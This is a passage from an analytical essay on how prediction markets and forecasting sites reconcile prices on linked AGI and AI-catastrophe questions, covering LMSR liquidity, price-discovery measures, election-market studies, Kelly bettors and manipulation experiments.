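Which price moves most depends on each market's liquidity and on how many shares the arbitrageur trades in it. The arbitrageur trades only about a fifth of a share on AGI for each share in the other two markets, so if the markets are equally liquid, the log-odds of AGI move only about a fifth as far. If all three markets are LMSRs with the same liquidity parameter b, the prices end at about 9.8 percent for "AGI and doom", 16.6 percent for doom given AGI, and 59 percent for AGI. The AGI price would move most only if its market were much thinner than the other two.

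Hanson's own design avoids this side effect because one LMSR covers every combination of outcomes. A bet on doom given AGI exchanges shares in "AGI without doom" for shares in "AGI and doom" and leaves the probability of AGI unchanged.

### Where the depth comes from

If liquidity determines which price moves, it matters why some markets have more of it. Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* that setting liquidity was "more (black) art than science". Dudík and colleagues' design lets an exchange put more liquidity behind the questions whose answers it values most. This is a sensible way to spend a subsidy, but a question's value to the exchange does not make its current price more likely to be right.

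The weights can be arbitrary. On Manifold, a question's creator pays a fee in mana, the site's play money, and the whole fee becomes the starting liquidity. In Eliza (2025), *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle*, a discussion among Manifold's users, one participant lists four levels, from 100 to 100,000 mana, each ten times the one before, so the tenfold difference in the LMSR example is one step on this scale. Manifold uses a different pricing formula, but the result is almost the same. If two pools opened at 50 percent, and the one with ten times the mana later stood at 20 percent and the other at 40, arbitrage would bring them together at 21.3 percent.

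On Manifold, the creator also chooses the opening probability, anywhere from 1 to 99 percent. Suppose a question on AGI by 2031 opened at 40 percent with 100 mana and is still at 40 percent after a year of trading. Another user then creates an identical question at 20 percent with 1,000 mana. An arbitrageur will pull the older price down to about 22 percent, even though the new price is one person's guess that nobody else has bet on yet.

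A site's rules can also make questions about catastrophe thinner than others. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* describes an earlier policy of adding 20 mana of liquidity for each of a question's first 50 traders and 5 mana for each one after that. Manifold could withhold this subsidy if a question could never resolve or could resolve only one way, and the guidance gives "Will all humans die by AI" as an example. A question that opened with 100 mana and attracted 50 traders would have 1,100 mana with the subsidy and 100 without it. If the price of an unsubsidized extinction question then rose above that of a subsidized question about a broader AI catastrophe, arbitrage would have moved the extinction price much further than the other. Moderators could make exceptions for valuable questions, and Manifold had ended the subsidy by November 2025.

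Supporters of the liquidity theory can reply that depth attracts people who know something, even if its origin is arbitrary. A trader who moves an LMSR price from p to r gains b ln(r/p) if the event happens and b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose the price is 20 percent and a trader correctly estimates the probability at 40 percent. Moving the price to 40 percent earns an average of about $105 if b is 1,000 and $10.50 if b is 100. The same research is worth ten times as much in the deeper market, so a trader with limited time should study that question first. Manifold also tells its users that liquidity increases the incentive to bet.

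Users' experience on Manifold supports this reply only in part, because the subsidy attracted trading but some of the traders were there to collect it. In the 2025 discussion, one user recalled that sorting questions by liquidity had been very useful for finding places to trade. But Eliza recalled that creators had also learned to bet against the liquidity the site added to their own questions, and could recover a 100-mana fee with as few as three or four traders. Some then created dozens of repetitive daily questions.

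Arbitrage itself might also shift liquidity toward more accurate markets, according to the forum post *arbitrage drains worse markets to feeds better ones*. In the LMSR example, if the true chance of AGI is 20 percent, the arbitrageur loses an average of 65 cents in the first market, which had the right price, and gains $9.09 in the second. Over many such questions, arbitrageurs move money from the less accurate market to the more accurate one. When the money comes from traders' own offers, the less accurate traders gradually have less to trade with. However, this takes many resolved questions, and a market on AGI by 2031 resolves only once. Until then, if the true chance is 40 percent, the arbitrageur is paying an average of $8.75 to move the correct price in the thin market down to 21.5.

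Depth also makes a wrong price more expensive to correct. Moving an LMSR price from 20 to 40 percent costs about $29 when b is 100 and $288 when b is 1,000. A trader with $29 could move the deeper market only to 22.3 percent. Devanur and colleagues proved that when each question has its own LMSR, traders with the same beliefs have the same effect as one trader with their combined budget, so ten traders with $29 each and the same beliefs could move it to 40 percent. If the deeper market stays near 20 percent, informed traders may agree with that price, or the few who disagree may not have $288 between them.

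## The case that the less informed or less watched price moves

The calculation of where two prices meet assumes that no trader knows anything about AI. If some do, the price that doesn't yet reflect the latest information may move more than the other, even if both markets are equally liquid.

Suppose a busy market and a quiet one both put AGI by 2031 at 30 percent, and both use LMSR with the same b. An AI laboratory then publishes a result that makes 40 percent a better estimate. Traders in the busy market buy YES until its price reaches 40 percent, but the quiet market stays at 30 because nobody is watching it. An arbitrageur buys NO in the busy market and YES in the quiet one until the prices meet at 34.8 percent. The informed traders still think 40 percent is right, so they push the busy market's price back to 40. Another round of arbitrage brings both prices to 37.4 percent, and a third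 to 38.7. If the informed traders have enough money to continue, both prices end at about 40 percent.

The busy price moved first and opened the gap, and the quiet price moved afterward and closed it. Price discovery is the process by which new information enters prices, and economists have two standard ways of measuring which market leads it. Either measure can show that one market leads even without arbitrage, because traders in the quiet market could also have copied the busy price.

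### Component shares

Both measures start from a model of error correction, in which each price moves part of the way toward the other in every period. Suppose the busy price closes 2 percent of the gap per period and the quiet price closes 8 percent, so that the gap shrinks by a tenth each time:

| | Busy market | Quiet market | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points |
| After 1 period | 20.4% | 38.4% | 18.0 points |
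| After 5 periods | 21.6% | 33.4% | 11.8 points |
| After 20 periods | 23.5% | 25.9% | 2.4 points |
| Eventually | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0 |

The quiet price does four fifths of the moving, which gives the busy market a component share of 0.8:

Component share of A = B's adjustment rate / (A's adjustment rate + B's adjustment rate)

Each starting price's component share is also its weight in the final price, since 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24. Researchers usually work in log-odds, which would give a final price of 23.3 percent.

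This is the same kind of weighted average as the liquidity-weighted meeting point. If one LMSR market has four times the liquidity of another, and arbitrageurs gradually bring their prices together, the more liquid market has a component share of 0.8 even if no trader has any information. A high component share therefore shows that a price adjusts little to the others, but not why.

The method also requires a price gap that should be zero. Identical contracts have such a gap, but two steps of a date ladder do not, because their prices can correctly differ. Under the product rule, the price of "AGI and doom" should equal the price of AGI times the price of doom given AGI, so a researcher could in principle measure which of the three prices adjusts when the equation fails.

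### Information shares

The financial economist Joel Hasbrouck proposed the other measure, the information share, in 1995. It treats the prices in different markets as imperfect readings of one underlying value, which changes as news arrives. Each market's price also makes moves that nobody could have predicted from past prices. A market's information share is the fraction of the variance in the underlying value that comes from its own unpredictable moves. For two markets whose unpredictable moves are uncorrelated, the formula is:

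Information share of A = (cA × sA)² / ((cA × sA)² + (cB × sB)²)

Here c is a market's component share and s is the standard deviation of its unpredictable moves. If the busy market has a component share of 0.8 and both markets typically make moves of the same size, the busy market's information share is 94 percent. If the quiet market's moves are four times as large as the busy market's, the two information shares are equal. In the extreme case, one price is frozen at 20 percent while another drifts toward it. The frozen price has a component share of 1 because it never adjusts, but an information share of 0 because it adds no new information.

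The calculation becomes ambiguous when both prices jump in the same period, because the data do not show which one moved first. The formula then assigns the shared movement to whichever market the researcher lists first. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation with the markets in every order and report the highest and lowest results, often with the midpoint.

### Nine venues in one election

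In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) applied both measures to prices on Donald Trump winning the 2024 US presidential election. They collected prices every five minutes from nine venues: Polymarket, Kalshi, the British betting exchange Betfair and six bookmakers. Their main analysis, which runs from January to November, uses only six venues because the data for Kalshi and one bookmaker start late and another bookmaker, Everygame, rarely changed its odds. It includes only the five-minute intervals with a usable price from all six venues, which leaves 16,460 intervals, or about 57 days' worth.

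| Venue | Information share (range) | Midpoint | Component share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 37.5–57.6% | 47.5% | 0.37 |
| Betfair | 26.7–47.4% | 37.1% | 0.41 |
| BetOnline | 2.7–19.3% | 11.0% | 0.18 |
| Bovada | 0.6–11.2% | 5.9% | 0.11 |
| Unibet | 0.4–8.4% | 4.4% | 0.08 |
| William Hill | 0–4.8% | 2.4% | −0.15 |

The midpoints for Polymarket and Betfair add up to nearly 85 percent, which is the paper's main result. However, all six midpoints add up to 108 percent because they average over different orderings, so the two exchanges have about 78 percent of the total. William Hill's negative component share means that its price tended to overshoot.

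Attention explains part of this lead. Bookmakers' staff set the odds and change them infrequently, while traders on an exchange can move a price at any hour. When a gunman shot at Trump on a Saturday evening in July 2024, Polymarket's price moved immediately, but the bookmakers' odds didn't change until staff updated them. The lead also shifted during the campaign. From May to July, Betfair and William Hill each had an information share of 30 to 45 percent, and Polymarket had 5 to 10 percent. By the autumn, when Polymarket was attracting far more money and press coverage, its share had risen to between 30 and 45 percent.

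Which venue leads also depends on how often the researcher samples the prices. In an analysis that included Everygame, Polymarket's share was 43 percent and Betfair's was 28 percent in five-minute data, but in hourly data Polymarket's was 12 percent and Betfair's was 43 percent. Aktuğ and Torul attribute this difference to the venues' designs. They describe Polymarket as an automated market maker that reprices instantly but has little depth, and Betfair as a deeper order book that reacts more slowly.

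Other sources contradict this description of Polymarket. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, say it switched from an automated market maker to an order book in late 2022. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, also describe an order book in their study of its 2024 election market. Aktuğ and Torul acknowledge in a footnote that it has elements of both designs, but defend calling it an automated market maker on the grounds that an algorithm determines its prices. If the other sources are right, Polymarket and Betfair both used order books, and the change of leader must have another cause.

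One possible cause is coarse price data. The recorded Polymarket price changed in only 1.1 percent of five-minute intervals, compared with 5.4 percent for Betfair, even though Polymarket supposedly reacts faster. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, counted 3.65 million trades in Polymarket's Trump, Biden and Harris contracts from January to early November, or about 41 per five-minute interval on average. Many trades happen at an unchanged price, but with so many trades, the recorded prices were probably much coarser than the actual trading.

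Stale quotes distort the results further. When a venue posts no new price, the analysis carries the old one forward for up to half an hour, so the venue's next update looks like one large, unpredictable move. The information share depends on squared moves, so ten moves of one point each contribute 10, while one move of ten points contributes 100. A bookmaker that reacts to the news late and in one jump can therefore appear more informative than an exchange that followed the news throughout.

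Everygame changed its odds in only 0.1 percent of intervals, but its information share was 21 percent in the five-minute data and 38 percent in the hourly data, second only to Betfair in the latter. Aktuğ and Torul treat this as an artifact. They also simulated 1,000 sets of markets that all contributed equally but updated at the real venues' rates. The uneven updating raised Everygame's measured share by 15 points and Betfair's by 48, so Betfair's apparent leadership may also be partly an artifact. Polymarket's result was more robust, as its share was still 40 percent when they used only intervals in which both it and Betfair had moved within the previous two hours.

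All of these figures are imprecise. The 90 percent confidence interval for Polymarket's information share runs from 1.8 to 84.4 percent, and leaving out William Hill, which had almost no information share of its own, reduces Polymarket's from 43 to 8 percent. Exchanges still rank above bookmakers in most of the paper's checks.

The venues' prices for the same event were 6.2 percentage points apart on average. Part of the gap comes from the bookmakers' profit margins, which Aktuğ and Torul did not remove when they converted odds into probabilities. A bookmaker that gives each of two candidates a 50 percent chance might offer odds that imply 52.5 percent for each. Still, one venue could evidently lead price discovery without the other prices catching up completely, and gaps can persist when closing them costs too much.

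### Information or liquidity

The paper's best evidence that information matters more than liquidity comes from Kalshi, which opened its election contracts on October 4, 2024. Over the next month, Kalshi had an information share of 41 percent, close to Polymarket's 44, despite much less trading. Aktuğ and Torul suggest that Kalshi gave informed Americans, who could not legally use Polymarket or Betfair, somewhere to trade. But the 90 percent confidence interval for Kalshi's share runs from 0.8 to 41.7 percent, and the researchers could not test the liquidity explanation directly because they had no comparable volume figures for each venue's contracts.

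Ng and colleagues compared contracts on the same election across Polymarket, Kalshi, the brokerage Robinhood, and PredictIt, an exchange that long limited how much each trader could bet. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) summarizes their results as showing that Polymarket's price predicted later prices on Kalshi, but not the reverse. Price differences lasted for long periods even between the two most liquid markets. Tsang and Yang report that which market led in the study depended on the markets' relative liquidity and the direction of large trades.

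The finding on relative liquidity supports the previous theory as much as this one, because a deeper market should lead whether or not its traders know more. The evidence from large trades is also ambiguous. When large traders bought more than they sold, prices tended to rise afterward across the platforms. The large traders may have known something that others did not yet know, or others may have followed them only because their orders had moved the price. Nechepurenko points out that an observer cannot easily distinguish the two.

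Depth and attention also tend to increase together. In *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, Tsang and Yang estimated how far a given amount of net buying moved prices in the 2024 election market. Their estimate fell from about 0.518 in the early months to 0.01 in October as trading grew. A market that became the leader over the same months might have done so because it had more informed traders, more money near the current price, or both. Separating these explanations would require two markets, one with better-informed traders and the other with more depth.

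### Elections and AI questions

These studies all concern a single presidential election, and prices in other markets can follow one another much faster. *OpenMarket* (2026) measured how quickly quotes on Polymarket react to prices on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. After Binance's price moved by at least 0.05 percent, the Polymarket quote took a median of about 347 milliseconds to change by one step. A person could hardly read the new price and place an order in that time, so programs must be placing many of the orders.

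Leadership is harder to measure for AI questions than in either case. Polymarket had $3.6 billion of trading on the 2024 election, compared with $78,000 listed in June 2026 for its question on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. A market with so little trading may display the same price for days, and stale quotes distort information shares most when that happens.

Identical AI contracts are also harder to find. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes criticize comparisons between exchanges for assuming that contracts are equivalent without showing that they are. The assumption matters less for a presidential election, whose winner is rarely in doubt for long. Kalshi's and Polymarket's contracts on an OpenAI announcement have different rules, so part of any gap between their prices may be permanent. An error-correction model would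 treat that part as a mistake that one market was slow to fix.

News about AI may also affect linked questions unevenly. An election result settles every contract on the winner at once, but a new model that programs better than its predecessor bears more directly on an "automated coder" than on a general AI that has to assemble a model car. Traders might quickly raise the price of the narrower milestone and have good reason to leave the broader one alone. The lack of movement is evidence of a mistake only if the two prices become incoherent, in which case at least one of them needs to change.

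### Attention and accuracy

The theory also needs attention to make prices better, or the less watched price would have nothing to learn from the other. Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, tested this on 679 resolved Polymarket questions. They ranked each question by dollars traded, number of transactions and number of accounts trading, and put those with an average rank in roughly the top quarter in a high-attention group. They measured accuracy by how far the YES price was from the outcome a week before resolution, counting a YES outcome as 100 and a NO outcome as 0. Combining their results within each level of attention gives:

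| | More attention | Less attention |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 171 | 508 |
| Price within 25 points of the outcome | 89% | 71% |
| Average error a week before | 8 points | 18 points |
| Average error a day before | 5 points | 10 points |

The less watched prices had about twice the average error of the high-attention ones. Mancino and colleagues emphasize that among questions whose price was within 25 points, the average error was about 3 points in both groups, so many less watched prices were very good. The less watched group did better when counting dollars instead of questions. About 65 percent of the money in the high-attention group was in accurately priced markets, compared with 73 percent in the less watched group. Most of that difference comes from two very large contracts on Trump and Kamala Harris winning the presidency.

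Those contracts also show a weakness of the measure. A week before the election, Trump's price was 66.7 percent, and because he won, the study counts it as a 33-point error. But if his true chance was two in three, that price was correct. Under this measure, a price of 67 percent for an event with a 67 percent chance is wrong by 44 points on average. The less watched questions may therefore have larger errors because their outcomes were harder to predict, like that of an even sports match.

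The sample also contains only heavily traded questions, drawn from the top 1,000 of more than 600,000. Even the less watched ones averaged nearly $6 million of trading. The results may not apply to a question on AGI with a few thousand dollars of trading, where the price might be the last opinion of one person who has since stopped looking.

Comparisons of whole exchanges give less support to the idea that attention makes prices more accurate. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* examined more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, 93 percent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 percent of Kalshi's and 67 percent of Polymarket's. Polymarket, whose prices led Kalshi's according to Ng and colleagues, had the worst record of the three. These figures cover every active political market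 on each exchange, so differences in the questions listed may explain part of the gap. An exchange's prices can also be the first to move after a shooting or a candidate's withdrawal and still be too extreme for a Senate race.

### Sites without trading

Nobody can trade on a contradiction between two Metaculus estimates, so each estimate moves only when people visit its question, even if the estimate on a linked question has changed.

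Recency weighting makes an estimate respond faster to those who do visit. One rule that Metaculus has used keeps each forecaster's latest answer, numbers the answers from oldest to newest, and gives answer number n a weight proportional to exp(√n). For a yes-or-no question, the published estimate is the weighted median, the probability with half of the total weight on either side. The effect depends on how many people have answered:

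| Forecasters on the question | Weight of the newest answer | Newest answers that hold half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 1.2% | 59 |
| 357 | 2.8% | 25 |
| 41 | 9% | 8 |

If the latest 59 of 1,900 people all answer above 40 percent, the estimate is above 40 percent, even if the other 1,841 answered 10 percent. The estimate on a popular question can therefore change quickly even if most of its forecasters don't return. But the weights depend on the order of the answers, not their age, so if nobody returns for a year, the estimate stays the same.

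It takes fewer forecasters to move the estimate on an unpopular question, but fewer visit it. Suppose important AI news appears, and 30 forecasters a month update a question with 1,900 answers, while one a month updates a linked question with 41. Answers given since the news will hold half the weight on the popular question after about two months, but on the unpopular one only after about eight. The two estimates may contradict each other in the meantime. If somebody posts about the contradiction and ten forecasters go to fix it, they can determine the unpopular estimate but will hold only about 11 percent of the weight on the popular one. The less watched estimate will probably move more, even if the ten forecasters don't know which estimate was better.

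This helps if the popular estimate reflects newer information, but it does harm if the 41 forecasters had thought carefully about a technical question and the 1,900 were reacting to headlines.

Automated forecasters could remove much of this delay, because a program can check every question each day. It would collect the site's questions, use a language model to identify pairs whose outcomes constrain each other, and read the resolution rules to confirm the link. It would then check whether the probabilities satisfy those constraints, much as researchers do when they test language models for consistency.

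The program would still have to decide what to submit. Its designer might have it defer to the question with more forecasters, in which case the less watched estimate moves because the designer assumed it was wrong. The program could instead change both probabilities a little, or research the question from scratch and submit an answer far from either one. A single program has limited influence on a site that gives its newest answer the same small weight as any other forecaster's. Many programs running on the same language model could have much more influence. If eight of a question's 41 forecasters were such programs and answered last, they would hold just over half the weight, and they might all make the same error.

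Some traders on exchanges specialize in links between contracts. In their study of political shocks, Tsang and Yang classified 2,176 accounts in Polymarket's presidential market as "advanced operators". Most of these used a function that converts NO shares on some candidates into YES shares on the others, which is common in arbitrage. They made up less than 1 percent of the roughly 232,000 accounts that traded the three main candidates. An exchange can rely on a few specialists to check its prices because each of them can trade large amounts. A specialist on a forecasting site has less influence, because they have only one answer on each question, however many contradictions they find.

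### The most quoted price

People who want to know how likely an event is often look up the price that everyone else quotes. Nechepurenko argues that such a price can become a focal point, an answer people settle on because they expect others to use it. A public probability combines scattered opinions into one figure, looks authoritative because there is money behind it, and is easier to cite than to replace.

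Media agreements strengthen this effect. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) reports that Polymarket has an exclusive agreement with Dow Jones covering *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and *MarketWatch*, and that rival exchanges have similar deals with CNN, CNBC and Fox. A trader in a small market may therefore see the probability quoted in the news before looking at any evidence. If the small market's price is 10 points lower, the trader can assume it is a bargain or spend hours working out why the quoted price is wrong. Many will buy, which raises the small market's price toward the quoted one.

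Copying a widely quoted price can be reasonable, since that price has already held up while many people bet against it. But copying also makes the quoted price look like a leader in the data. When other markets follow it, their adjustment rates rise and so does its component share, even if it first moved on false news.

Whether copying the leader is a mistake depends on what the leader is reacting to, as two episodes from 2024 show. After the June debate between Joe Biden and Trump, the price of a Trump victory on Polymarket rose by about 11 cents at its peak, but four hours later it was only 2 cents higher than before the debate. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, the price also rose by about 11 cents, and the increase lasted. Copying the peak price would have caused an error of about 9 cents in June, judged by the price four hours later, but not in July.

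Nechepurenko adds that Polymarket had the most influence on public discussion from June to August, before the market reached its full depth in the autumn. A price can become well known while a moderate amount of money can still move it. It may stay well known as the market improves, or the market may later lose depth without journalists noticing.

The most quoted forecast of when AGI will arrive often comes from Metaculus, where nobody stakes money. News stories have reported its median date for weak AGI, but they are less likely to mention forecasts of the interval between two milestones or the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives in the 2030s. If the median date moves by two years, forecasters and traders on linked questions have a reason to reconsider. A change in a rarely quoted forecast has little effect on the well-known date, even when the rarely quoted forecast is the first to reflect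 good evidence.

Copying can also create errors when two questions only look alike. For example, Kalshi has a contract on whether a company will announce AGI before 2031. If a trader sold it because Metaculus gives general AI a lower probability by then, the sale would push Kalshi's less quoted price toward a forecast of a different event.

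## The case that traders' beliefs and capital decide

If a trader sells Kalshi's contract on an AGI announcement because Metaculus's forecast is lower, the contract's price may fall only briefly. Other traders who thought the old price was right will buy until it returns. On this theory, arbitrage sets only the relation between two prices, and their level depends on what traders believe about AI.

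In the earlier LMSR example, arbitrage moved prices of 20 and 40 percent for AGI by 2031 to 21.5 percent, close to the first market's price because that market had ten times the liquidity. A trader who is confident that the probability is 40 percent can then buy YES in both markets until both prices reach 40 percent, which costs about $296. That was originally the price in the less liquid market, but it becomes the price in both if nobody who disagrees has enough money left to push them down again.

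### Kelly bettors

The standard model of how much such traders bet is the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. It amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a trader with wealth w gives an event probability p, and a YES share costs m. Buying q shares leaves the trader with w + q(1 − m) if the event happens and w − qm if it doesn't, so they choose q to maximize

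p ln(w + q(1 − m)) + (1 − p) ln(w − qm)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = w(p − m) / (m(1 − m))

A negative q means buying that many NO shares. Every YES share has a matching NO share, so the traders' quantities must add up to zero. The term m(1 − m) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

m = (w1p1 + w2p2 + …) / (w1 + w2 + …)

The price is therefore the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) derives this result for traders who take the price as given and don't infer from it what others know.

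For example, suppose that only two people bet on AGI by 2031. The price settles at 60 cents, since (300 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.3) / 400 = 0.6:

| | Optimist | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $300 | $100 |
| Probability of AGI by 2031 | 70% | 30% |
| Purchase at a price of 60 cents | 125 YES shares for $75 | 125 NO shares for $50 |
| Wealth if AGI arrives | $350 | $50 |
| Wealth if it doesn't | $225 | $175 |

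If the skeptic had the $300 and the optimist the $100, the price would be 40 cents, although neither has changed their mind.

Traders' confidence affects the price in the same way as their money. Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this multiplies their weight in the price by that fraction. A cautious expert who stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount has no more influence than a confident amateur who stakes the full amount but has a quarter of the expert's money.

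Arbitrage between two markets on the same question effectively combines their bettors into one market. If Kelly bettors with a total of $9,000 in one market put the probability at 20 percent on average, and others with a total of $1,000 in the second put it at 40 percent, the prices meet at 22 percent. This resembles the liquidity-weighted average, but the weights are the bettors' wealth, which an observer cannot determine from an order book.

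### Whether the price is the average belief

The result depends on traders' attitudes to risk. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit, so they bet their whole budget on even a small advantage. At a price of 20 cents, a dollar buys five YES shares but only 1.25 NO shares. Supply and demand therefore balance when traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies hold 20 percent of the money, and those who think it is less likely hold 80 percent.

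Such a price is a poor measure of the average belief. At a price of 20 percent, the traders with 80 percent of the money might be certain that the event won't happen, while the rest put its probability just above 20 percent, which makes the average about 4 percent. Or the traders with 80 percent of the money might put the probability just below 20 percent while the rest are certain that the event will happen, which makes the average about 36 percent. In general, when the price is m, the average can be anywhere between m² and 2m − m².

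In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that this was a worst case. They calculated prices for traders with various attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within a percentage point of the average belief, unless traders were risk-neutral. The gap grew when beliefs were more spread out and when prices were close to 0 or 100 percent.

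Both conditions probably hold for AI catastrophe. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared prices on American football games with probabilities from a free contest that averaged 1,320 players per game. Prices tended to be further from 50 percent than the players' average belief, which is consistent with traders being more cautious than Kelly bettors. If traders on AI catastrophe behave similarly, a price of 5 percent would understate their average belief.

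Manski accepted the result for Kelly bettors in a postscript, and concluded that the price generally depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, had called the dispute a red herring because supporters of prediction markets claim only that prices forecast well. That is a fair reply about accuracy, but both sides of the dispute give money a central role in explaining why a price is where it is.

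Traders with consistent beliefs can still produce incoherent prices. The two forecasters from earlier had average probabilities of 60 percent for AGI, 30 percent for doom given AGI and 24 percent for both. If they are equally rich Kelly bettors who treat each question separately, those averages become the prices. But coherence requires a conditional price of 40 percent, since 24 is 40 percent of 60. The conditional market gives both forecasters' views equal weight, but the one who expects doom also has the higher probability of AGI, so their view should count for more in a world where AGI arrives.

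### Three prices and the traders behind them

Suppose the price is 60 percent for AGI by 2040, 20 percent for catastrophe given AGI, and 5 percent for catastrophe overall. The first two prices imply at least 12 percent for the third. Assume for simplicity that people would survive the catastrophe and could collect their winnings.

An arbitrageur can buy a YES share on catastrophe for 5 cents, a fifth of a NO share on AGI for 8 cents, and a NO share on catastrophe conditional on AGI for 80 cents. If AGI arrives, either the YES share or the conditional share pays $1. If it doesn't, the arbitrageur gets the 80 cents back and another 20 cents from the fifth of a share on AGI. The set costs 93 cents and always returns at least $1.

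The prices would become coherent if catastrophe rose to 12 percent, if catastrophe given AGI fell to 8.3 percent, or if AGI fell to 25 percent. Which of these happens depends on where traders are willing to defend their price. If Kelly bettors with an average belief equal to the starting price trade each question, arbitrage produces these results:

| | AGI | Catastrophe given AGI | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
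| Starting prices | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| $10,000 behind catastrophe, $1,000 behind the conditional | 59.7% | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| $1,000 behind catastrophe, $10,000 behind the conditional | 59.7% | 19.0% | 11.4% |

The AGI question has $10,000 behind it in both cases, and its price hardly moves because the trade needs few of its shares. The market's p(doom) is twice as high in the last row as in the row above, although the average belief on each question is the same in both rows.

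Devanur and colleagues recount a proof by Lance Fortnow and Rahul Sami that traders whose budgets are too small for their ideal trade may not move a set of prices toward their beliefs. A price on one linked question can therefore move in a direction that nobody's opinion about that question explains.

### Trading one leg

Someone who trusts the first two prices and thinks only the catastrophe price is wrong doesn't need the other legs of the arbitrage. A Kelly bettor with $1,000 who puts the probability of catastrophe at 12 percent would spend about $74 on catastrophe shares at 5 cents. If that estimate is correct, the average profit is $103, but there is an 88 percent chance of losing the $74. Spending the same $74 on the full arbitrage would earn about $5.50 for certain.

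The choice affects which price moves. The single purchase raises the catastrophe price and doesn't affect the other two, while the arbitrage puts pressure on all three. A skeptic about AI risk might see the same contradiction and sell only the conditional share. If traders making single bets like these supply most of the money traded on a contradiction, the correction reflects their opinions about AI.

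Traders with strong opinions can also make the contradiction worse. An arbitrageur might buy the 93-cent set before pessimists push the conditional price from 20 to 30 percent and people who think catastrophe absurd push the catastrophe price from 5 to 3 percent. The catastrophe share is then worth 3 cents, the AGI share 8 and the conditional share 70, for a total of 81 cents. The set will still return at least $1 if held to the end, but an arbitrageur who has to sell early, perhaps to repay a loan, loses 13 percent.

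The trade is more attractive than before, because the whole set now costs 85 cents and guarantees a profit of 15 cents instead of 7. A new buyer needs three tenths of a NO share on AGI instead of a fifth, since the conditional share now refunds only 70 cents. But the traders who understand the trade best may already have spent their money on it. In *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, Tsang and Yang connect this problem to Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's theory of the limits of arbitrage, in which a lack of funds can stop traders from closing price gaps they know about.

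### The trader who held down Obama's price

A single trader seems to have kept such a gap open during the 2012 US presidential election. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every trade in the election market on Intrade, a now-closed exchange. In the last few months of the campaign, Barack Obama's price was 5 to 10 percentage points lower on Intrade than on Betfair. In the last two weeks, one account supplied about a third of the money bet on his opponent, Mitt Romney, on Intrade.

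On the afternoon of Election Day, Intrade's order book contained offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71 percent, and bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30. Betfair's price moved as news came in, but Intrade's stayed near 70. The trader, who lost almost $7 million in all, spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes that evening to hold the prices there. When he withdrew at about 9 p.m., Obama's price on Intrade quickly jumped to Betfair's level, and when he returned an hour later, the gap reopened.

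Arbitrageurs could not easily overpower him because they needed cash on both exchanges, had to deal with Betfair's use of British pounds, and could not send new money to Intrade at short notice. At 7:30 p.m., breaking through the ceiling on Obama's price would have taken more than $100,000.

Arbitrage within Intrade was also active. The busiest account traded almost 4 million contracts and made $61,871 without risking more than $9,877, mainly by selling all 22 candidates' contracts at once when their prices added up to more than 100 percent. Trades like these keep the total close to 100 percent, but they don't determine whether Obama is at 70 and Romney at 30 or Obama is at 80 and Romney at 20. The large trader had far more influence on the level of prices than the arbitrageurs did.

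Rothschild and Sethi could not establish his motive. He might have believed Romney would win, but Romney contracts were cheaper on Betfair, so they suspect he wanted to make Romney's campaign look stronger. They also found that 87 percent of traders never switched between betting on Obama and betting on Romney, and that arbitrageurs accounted for 16 percent of the volume.

A large trader has less power over a price when those who disagree have enough money to bet the other way. In October 2024, a few accounts bet about $30 million on Trump on Polymarket, and opponents responded by betting on Harris. Tsang and Yang estimate that by then, $1 million of net buying would move a price of 50 percent by only about a quarter of a percentage point. In their study of political shocks, they also found heavy trading on both sides after Biden left the race, yet Trump's price was only about 2 cents lower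 four hours later.

### Whether traders defend their prices

If opinions set a price, the effect of a trade that carries no information should soon fade. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* on 817 Manifold questions, including many about AI. They randomly pushed each price up 5 points, pushed it down 5 points or left it alone. A quarter of the effect had disappeared after a week and about 44 percent after 60 days, when nearly 3 of the 5 points remained.

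This is a difficulty for the theory, because an arbitrageur's push could also last for months even if it was in the wrong direction. But Rasooly and Rozzi's own model shows why a push can last even among traders with firm opinions. Each trader will bet only a limited amount, so eleven simulated traders with fixed and widely different beliefs reversed only about 40 percent of the push. When the simulated traders also learned from the price, they reversed even less of it.

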